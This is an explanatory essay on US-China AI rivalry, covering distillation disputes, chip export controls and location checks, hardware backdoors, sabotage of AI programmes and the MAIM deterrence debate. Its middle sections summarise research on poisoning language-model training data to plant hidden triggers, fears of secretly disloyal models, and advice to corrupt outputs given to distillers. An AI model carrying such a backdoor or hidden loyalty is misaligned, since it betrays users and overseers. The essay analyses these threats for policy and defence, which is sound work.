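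The day before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Chinese state media called it a ploy to delay China. The Global Times said his remarks were "packed with containment provisions targeting China", and the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

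They were partly right about the essay. Amodei wrote that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. He also wanted to stop sales of chip-making equipment and crack down on distillation, smuggling and the remote use of data centres. But he was asking American companies, including his own, to slow down too, and he wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation. President Trump would probably not have rejected the essay if Washington had designed it as a ploy. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to keep it that way. His answer may have worried Beijing more than the essay did, since he decides American policy.

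Chinese commentators were wary of safety talks even before Amodei wrote. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, had warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment. Xiao suggests a deeper reason for caution, which is that Western officials tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often think trust has to exist before cooperation starts. An American proposal to begin with rules can therefore look to Beijing like a demand that China take the risk first.

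### Why the weaker side reads restraint differently

China has far less computing power than the United States, though estimates of the gap differ. The Economist cites a rough estimate that China has one-seventh as much. Mahmood cites another, that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. If both were right and measured the same thing, Google would own five-sevenths of American computing power, which is hard to believe when Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are also building huge data centres. The estimates may differ in whether they count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

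A slowdown's effect on the gap between the United States and China depends on its terms, including when it begins. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 7 units of computing power and grows by 50 percent a year, while China has 1 unit and doubles every year. China would catch up in just under seven years. A freeze today would hold the ratio at 7 to 1, while one four years from now would hold it at about 2.2 to 1. China would therefore have good reason to want any freeze to come later, even if it worried about the dangers of AI as much as the United States did.

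If the rule instead let each country use at most 1 unit for training, the United States would give up six-sevenths of its capacity and China would give up nothing. A ban on training models more capable than today's best would also help the country that was behind, because it could keep catching up until it reached the limit. But if the same agreement cut off chips and distillation, China would lose its two quickest ways of catching up. Amodei wanted to combine a slowdown with both of these restrictions, among other measures.

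Trump warns that regulation would help China, and Chinese state media warn that a slowdown would hold China back. Both could be right, because they may have different rules in mind, and each side tends to picture the rules that would hurt it. China has also resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind, and has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that this condition may no longer seem necessary, because Chinese laboratories have released several impressive models since April. If the adviser is right, a narrower gap in AI capabilities would make China easier to negotiate with, but would also make American officials more anxious.

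### Theft, export controls and poisoned answers

The argument over distillation confuses the technique with the way companies get access to the model. Both the American agencies and China's commerce ministry accept that the technique is often legitimate. The fraudulent accounts and disguised locations are hard to defend, because Anthropic restricts access from China and its terms forbid such use. The ministry's comparison with American companies that distil Chinese models is weak, because Chinese developers who publish their weights have invited everyone to use them.

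Even so, "theft" fits some of this behaviour better than the rest. Anthropic sells Claude's ordinary answers, so collecting them under a false name looks more like breach of contract or fraud than stealing a secret. Extracting a hidden chain of thought is closer to espionage, because the developer deliberately withholds it. Just Security argues more broadly that Chinese laboratories gain frontier capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them, and that those capabilities may then reach China's military. The first claim is awkward for American developers. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaints beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement doesn't excuse fake accounts, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that training on other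 people's work without permission is always theft.

It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy. Mahmood argues that a regular cycle of distilling and releasing explains better than independent invention why the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months. That may be right, but published research, shared methods and the movement of staff could also produce a steady lag. A count of exchanges indicates how much text a company collected but doesn't measure how much that text improved its model.

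Export controls are interference in the broad sense, but they are open, and a government is normally entitled to decide what its companies sell abroad. China can read the rules, protest and build its own chips, whereas the victim of a hidden defect may not know what needs fixing. This is a good reason to distinguish denying a rival technology from sabotaging its systems. Even so, chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI more than any publicly known covert act has slowed American AI.

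American critics of China also treat denial as sabotage when it suits their case. In a chapter on how China could subvert and sabotage American AI, Mahmood includes "hoarding talent", citing DeepSeek researchers who had to hand in their passports. If keeping one's own researchers at home counts as slowing a rival down, so does keeping one's own chips at home. Calling both denial would be more consistent.

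Corrupted outputs are the hardest case, because the American agencies recommend something similar. They advise companies that suspect malicious distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the distiller gains less. A company could close a suspicious account, which would be denial. It could quietly give answers that were correct but less useful for training, for example by leaving out the reasoning. Or it could plant errors, or even a backdoor, that would surface later in the Chinese model.

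Planting errors would be sabotage, though self-defence might justify it. That justification is fairly strong while the damage stays with the company that cheated, but it weakens as the damage spreads, and a corrupted model could harm hospitals or schools that had nothing to do with the fraud. If Moonshot really did pass its customers' requests to Claude, altered answers would also have reached people who were asking Kimi for help. The agencies wrote of reducing the payoff, which fits the milder approach better. But a subtle alteration is meant to go unnoticed, so a Chinese developer could not tell which approach an American company had taken. A Chinese laboratory that finds a strange fault in its model can now cite published American advice to support its suspicions.

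### How much of it is sabotage

None of these accusations comes with public proof that either government has sabotaged the other's AI development. The Ding verdict establishes theft, and the evidence for large-scale distillation is substantial even if some of the details are wrong. The export controls are public record. The posts about data centres were real but reached almost nobody. Volt Typhoon and the time-centre case involve access that could be used for sabotage, and in both the accuser inferred that purpose from the choice of target. The attacks on DeepSeek disrupted its service, but no public evidence ties them to the American government.

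The most specific fears, of poisoned training data and secretly disloyal models, rest on laboratory research, the R1 experiment and each side's record of espionage. This evidence justifies guarding training data carefully, but isn't enough to assume that sabotage has already happened. Successful sabotage would be hard to detect, though, and a government that found some might keep quiet to protect its sources.

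## Whether a rival's chips can be trusted

American officials fear diversion, in which exported AI chips end up with buyers whom the export rules exclude. Chinese buyers fear that the same chips contain a backdoor, which is a hidden way in, or a kill switch, which would let someone else disable them remotely. A seller who adds a tracking function eases the fear of diversion but gives Chinese buyers more reason to suspect a backdoor or kill switch.

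### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to meet American export rules. The US government blocked it anyway in April 2025, then relented in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

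The regulator gave two reasons, which TRT World quotes. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither reason shows that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. The lawmakers were proposing a rule for future exports, and a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product. The regulator published no technical evidence and did not need any, because, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

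Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against American commentators and policymakers who wanted to make kill switches compulsory. Nvidia would lose customers worldwide if someone found a backdoor, which gave it good reason to tell the truth but also to deny any backdoor that existed. It also might not know about a backdoor that somebody else had added.

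That month Reuters reported that American investigators had been hiding trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging or the server cases, so they were not evidence against the chips themselves, but they did show that American officials were secretly following hardware.

Beijing then acted against foreign chips in general. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove the chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on the rest case by case.

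Fear of backdoors could explain these steps, but so could a wish to create customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The 30 percent line suggests industrial policy played a large part, because a kill switch would be just as dangerous in a nearly finished data centre.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

American fears of diversion have a firmer basis, although nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, had the same middle estimate, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

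In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers and swapped labels (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*, 2026), which could fool an inspector who only counts boxes.

The Chip Security Act is meant to make diversion easier to detect. The original Senate bill of May 2025 would have required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later text offered as an addition to the annual defence bill, gives the Commerce Department a year and a choice of methods. The department could require regular on-site audits, regular assurances from an American company that keeps control of the chips, or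 a "ping" check, which estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. It could also approve another method that gives significant confidence. The rule would cover data-centre chips exported to any foreign country, including those sold legally to China, but not chips in the United States.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at short notice. Rehman would also make the department's optional record of each chip's location compulsory, because it could help verify a future treaty.

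### What a reply time can prove

For a ping check, each chip needs a secret key. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server therefore satisfies

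*d* ≤ 300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometres away. This limit is based on the speed of light, because a verifier who wants proof has to allow for the fastest possible route. The chip is probably much closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and network equipment adds delays.

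A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying a reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Putting a relay next to the server doesn't help, because the relay must wait for the distant chip to sign. The random number prevents the chip from preparing its answers in advance. The key is the weak point, since anyone who extracts it from the chip can answer from wherever the chip is supposed to be.

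A slow reply proves little, because either a congested network or a smuggled chip could cause it. With more servers, the verifier can narrow the location further, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more. The CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. That may be realistic for an estimate based on typical network speeds, but strict proof at that distance would require a reply within about half a millisecond, so the server would have to be nearby. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip, which matters because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

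### The industry's objection and the defence bill

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade group, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that a rushed mandate could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the act, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

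Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt the software, which can track processors for American government audits. It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is fairer to object that they are untested, since a system that works for honest customers may not work against smugglers.

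A scandal at Nvidia gave the bill momentum. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy. Beijing has denied that the woman was a spy, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). Even if true, the allegation would not show that anyone had diverted a chip. Huang's testimony to the Senate on 3 December is better evidence of diversion, because Faisal reports that he acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Criticism of Huang, and doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed export law, pushed lawmakers of both parties to back new controls, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

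By 8 December the House's defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

The Chinese embassy had condemned the three bills in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a statement in which the embassy's spokesperson complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and did not mention backdoors.

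### Why nobody can prove that a chip is clean

An investigator who finds no backdoor in a chip may have looked in the wrong place. Testing the chip's behaviour can also miss a backdoor, because it can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If the trigger is a secret 128-bit number, a tester who tried a trillion numbers a second for a billion years would cover about one ten-billionth of the possibilities.

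The designer doesn't have to be involved either. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed how a factory could weaken a random-number generator based on one of Intel's designs. They altered the doping of some transistors (the impurities that determine how silicon conducts) without changing the wiring. This reduced the maximum number of guesses an attacker would need to predict a number from 2^128 to about four billion. The weakened design still passed its built-in self-test. Sugawara and colleagues (2014) later found that an electron microscope could reveal changes in doping.

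In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) made a working chip with a different kind of backdoor, a tiny component that collects a little electric charge whenever a nearby wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away. An unusual sequence of instructions fills the component faster than it leaks, which gives the attacker's program full control of the processor.

To find changes like these, an investigator can strip a chip down, photograph it under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method on four chips that one of them had designed earlier. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team made 40 small changes to the design files, and the other team looked for places where chip and file no longer matched. The second team found 37 of the 40, including every change to the files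 for the 90, 65 and 40 nanometre chips. The three it missed were in the file for the 28 nanometre chip, which has the smallest features. The team also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which engineers build a chip.

This is a good result for chips of that size. But the H20 belongs to a generation of Nvidia chips with about 80 billion transistors, made on a much finer process. At the same rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, checking a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. X-rays can show finer details without stripping the chip layer by layer, but the sharpest images so far cover samples only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide.

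The microscope method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If a fraction *s* of the chips contain a backdoor and the buyer examines *n* of them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Examining 50 chips gives a 99.5 percent chance if one chip in ten has a backdoor, but even examining 100 gives only a 63 percent chance if one in a hundred does. A kill switch meant to shut down a whole data centre would have to be in a large share of the chips, so sampling is more likely to catch it than to catch a few altered chips meant for one customer.

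The biggest problem for a Chinese buyer is that comparing a chip with its design requires a design the buyer can trust. The comparison can show that a factory departed from Nvidia's plans, but it would miss a backdoor that Nvidia put in the plans, because the chip would match them. A Chinese buyer also does not have those plans.

### Electronics for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector can help, but its full readings would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Engineers put a small computer, called an "information barrier", between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the readings and shows only a green or red light. The host country fears that the device will store or transmit secrets, while the inspector fears that it will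 show green for a fake.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began working on such devices under their Trilateral Initiative of 1996. Britain and Norway later designed one together, keeping it simple enough for both to understand every part.

Random choice gives the inspector some protection. The host might supply ten identical devices, and the inspector would pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has altered one, the inspector has a 10 percent chance of using it and a 90 percent chance of dismantling it. This only helps if the inspector can recognise the alteration. The inspector also has to choose before the measurement, because the host won't let a device leave after it has recorded secrets.

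*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) suggests using old processors to inspect warheads. Kütt and Glaser built a device around the 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple II home computer. Its designers had no reason to expect this use, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for it. Someone could forge a 6502 today, but the real chip has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under a microscope.

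The idea relies on what the makers could have known rather than on anyone's honesty. It works for a checking device that has little to calculate. A processor that performs about a million steps a second can compare a few radiation readings but could not train an AI model or keep up with the traffic in a data centre.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

A number can also arouse suspicion when its origin is unexplained. Many secure internet connections depend on elliptic curves, equations whose coefficients everyone has to agree on. For a standard that the United States adopted in 2000, the NSA supplied "seed" numbers that determined the coefficients of several widely used curves. It did not explain how it chose the seeds.

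Engineers fed each seed through a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from a desired result. This prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly, but the agency could still have tried one seed after another. If it had known of a secret weakness in one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve after about a million attempts. Nobody found such a weakness or could rule one out. The suspicion that the NSA had done this became more plausible after Snowden's leaks in 2013 pointed to an NSA backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, another cryptographic standard.

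An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying to guess the phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

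This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because a clock leaves far less room for trying one seed after another. If it counted in seconds, a day would offer only 86,400 starting points. The NSA could still have picked a convenient moment, so the finding is not complete proof. It also concerns only how the agency chose the curves, and doesn't rule out weaknesses that nobody knew about at the time.

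The NSA could have avoided most of this suspicion by writing down its method and publishing it with the seeds. Cryptographers now often take such constants from sources that leave little room for choice, like the digits of pi. Before any dispute begins, chipmakers could likewise record who made each design decision, which software they used and what happened at each stage of manufacture. Such records would help, though less than a published method helps with seeds. Anyone can check a seed by rerunning the calculation, but a chip's buyer has to trust that the records describe the chip that was delivered.

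### When monitoring looks like a weapon

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it should not worry buyers. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a ping check would read no data and could not slow a chip down, and that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Huizenga's text only bars interpreting the act as directing the commerce secretary to require a kill switch. That limits what officials can demand under this act, but it doesn't stop Nvidia from adding a kill switch or Congress from requiring one later. The text also provides for yearly studies of how to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which a suspicious reader could take as preparation for remote control.

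The CAIS Action Fund also finds it reassuring that Nvidia could add the check with a software update. This may be the part that most alarms a Chinese buyer. If Nvidia can add a location check to chips it has already sold, it can presumably add other functions too, and an American government might order it to. A buyer can refuse updates or disconnect the chips from the internet, but then the ping check no longer works.

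American security specialists also worry about hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might use it to locate or disable chips in sensitive American systems, because the same chips go to American and allied customers.

The dilemma also applies to Chinese equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Such a device might be for maintenance, but an American grid operator has little reason to assume so.

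The best replies are proposals to make the monitor trustworthy without changing the AI chip. One is to publish the monitor's complete design, as the OpenTitan project has done for a security chip. Buyers could then check that the design contains no command to shut anything down, but they would still have to confirm that the manufactured monitor matches the design.

Joint manufacture could help with that. Engineers from both countries could watch production and randomly choose which chips to use and which to examine. This is unrealistic for the most advanced AI chips because neither government would want the other's engineers in its best factories. It is more promising for a simple monitoring chip made on an older process, such as the 90 nanometre process on which Puschner and colleagues found every change.

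The monitor could also be an add-on device outside the AI chip. If the connection can physically carry signals only from the chip to the monitor, the monitor cannot send a shutdown command. The buyer can open and inspect spare copies. But the buyer can also unplug the device or feed it false signals, so the seller needs tamper-evident seals and occasional visits.

An open, jointly made add-on would greatly reduce Chinese fears about the monitor, but it would not protect against a backdoor already inside the AI chip. China can avoid that risk by using its own chips, but American inspectors would then have to examine hardware they did not design. Some proposals for checking data centres therefore avoid relying on a jointly trusted chip.

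## Sabotage as a threat and as a deterrent

A hidden function in a chip is one way to damage a rival's AI programme. An attacker could also corrupt the training data or software, recruit an insider, cut the power or bomb its facilities. Each of these methods has worked against some target, though no government is publicly known to have used them to halt another's AI development. Some strategists still expect such attacks and want to use the threat of them to keep the peace.

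### What sabotage has achieved

The best-known case of covert sabotage against a strategic programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The worm made the centrifuges run at harmful speeds while their operators saw normal readings, so Iranian engineers looked for faults in their own equipment. It probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

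Saboteurs can also get in through software that outsiders maintain. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a computer was taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many systems use. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who ran the project. Freund caught it largely by luck, before most systems had installed it. AI developers depend on a lot of free software that small groups of volunteers maintain.

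An insider can sabotage AI development faster than an outsider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Social media users claimed that the intern had disrupted work on more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this a gross exaggeration and said its commercial products were unaffected, but it later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. No evidence connects the intern to a foreign government. A senior engineer working for an intelligence service could presumably do more damage and hide it better.

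The evidence on poisoned training data comes from experiments. Mahmood's figure of 250 documents comes from a study published in October 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Many specialists had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

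But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and easy to notice. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could give a model a subtle flaw or a secret loyalty, and leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken their effect.

Hackers have also cut off electricity. In December 2015 an attack that the United States and Ukraine blamed on Russia left about 225,000 Ukrainian customers without power, but engineers restored it within hours. An outage that short would do little harm to AI developers, because they regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. They need these copies anyway because hardware often fails. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, most of them from faulty hardware, and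 still kept training running more than 90 percent of the time. Destroying power transformers would do more harm, since replacements are scarce.

Armed forces began to hit large data centres in 2026. On 1 March, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, according to Fortune (2026). Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had used copies to resume work elsewhere,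 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. One was a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, the largest data centre in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the sites also held Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. A few days later Ukraine struck another data centre, which Sberbank was still building.

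These attacks show that drones can put a data centre out of action for months. They are weaker evidence of whether a state could stop a superpower's AI programme, because AWS customers moved their workloads to other regions and neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to halt the training of a leading model. Both countries were also already at war, whereas a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would probably start a war.

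### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the fear of such attacks could hold states back. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The argument has five steps:

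1. If one state alone controls superintelligence, its rivals' survival is in danger.
2. The rivals can see this coming.
3. They can stop it by sabotaging the project.
4. Their threat to do so is credible.
5. Each state therefore holds back from a bid for dominance.

The three authors offered this as both a forecast and a policy. They think states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans it, and they suggest ways to make the threats less dangerous. States would agree on a ladder of escalation that starts with covert interference and ends with missiles. They would discuss which activities would provoke an attack. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would not fortify them heavily. They would also accept inspections, so that nobody had to rely on spies alone to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

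Critics have attacked every step. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered many of them that September.

### Would sole control threaten survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state whose AI systems do the work of superhuman scientists and quickly design new weapons, and perhaps defences that make a rival's nuclear missiles useless. If the state lost control of its AI, even its allies would be in danger.

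Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. In 2025 they put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A nuclear power could also protect enough of its weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months might grow enormously once AI systems did all the research on their own successors, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". Mazarr, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, expects more gradual progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that AI will advance unevenly across fields and that turning a discovery into a working weapon takes years.

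A rival can be afraid without settling this question. It has to decide whether to accept the risk that the pessimists are right, and its decision depends partly on what it thinks the leading state wants. Hendrycks and Khoja say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) objects that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. The United States might only need to reassure its rivals enough that war looked worse than waiting, because they would also be unsure whether AI could give it such power.

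Their analysis also shows why that is difficult. Suppose the United States publicly promises not to use AI to threaten other states' survival, and breaking the promise would damage its reputation. The promise is convincing only if that damage would outweigh what an aggressive American government could gain by breaking it. Otherwise, an aggressive government would make the same promise and break it later. The more power superintelligence seems likely to confer, the greater the damage has to be, and a state that dominated the world might not care much about its reputation. A sincere government could also be replaced by one willing to break the promise.

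### Can states see it coming?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM fails mainly on this point. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 by building its R1 model with far less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly through better algorithms. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track, and be spread across many laboratories. A spy who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can usually steal the work as well, so the rival has a strong reason to stop the spying on which MAIM depends. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise warns against assuming that great powers will recognise the critical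 threshold before a rival crosses it.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that misreads a satellite picture is more likely to attack if it has already threatened to act on such evidence than if it is merely worried about its rival.

Monitoring a rival is also of little use without a clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis replies that companies are automating their research gradually, so there is no obvious point at which the line is crossed, and that a full recursion might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that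 most projections allow months or years for a response.

They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because a rival would have little reason to black out the country in peacetime. The threat also didn't keep Volt Typhoon from breaking into energy networks and staying there for years. It may have deterred damage but not preparation for it, and preparation is what a rival most wants to stop in AI development.

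Inspections would make the line easier to watch, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is credible only if inspectors can see a rival cross the line, and the inspectors would arrive only after the threat had worked. A state could instead threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but that would be ordinary coercion and much more likely to start a war. Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see than a recursion, though such a line would also stop a lot of harmless work.

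### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

A state whose data centre is sabotaged can rebuild it or move the work to another one. Wildeford and Delaney think a determined government could also put data centres underground or spread training over many sites. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he never saw it stop either of them, even when the players used missiles. He admits the sample is small.

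The problem gets worse as the number of targets grows. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND paper by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, sets out several objections to MAIM. Mazarr restates one of them, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres produce so much heat that they are hard to bury, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a few suppliers make the best hardware. A state could overcome these obstacles, but doing so would take years and money that it would rather put into the race. This is a good argument for the near future, but it also means that MAIM weakens as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert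 interference, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, says that a regime based on sabotage needs AI projects that are open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt, but secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals. There may be no such level of security, because a skilled criminal group might eventually find the same weakness that a foreign intelligence service relies on.

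### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The United States said in 2018 that it might answer some non-nuclear attacks on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney read this as covering a severe enough cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American AI project would have to weigh the possibility of being dominated later against an immediate risk of nuclear war, and might well choose to wait. The American government could guess this and dismiss the threat of sabotage as a bluff.

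The deeper objection in the RAND critique is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after any first strike, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, states must be ready to attack first, on ambiguous evidence. The critique warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

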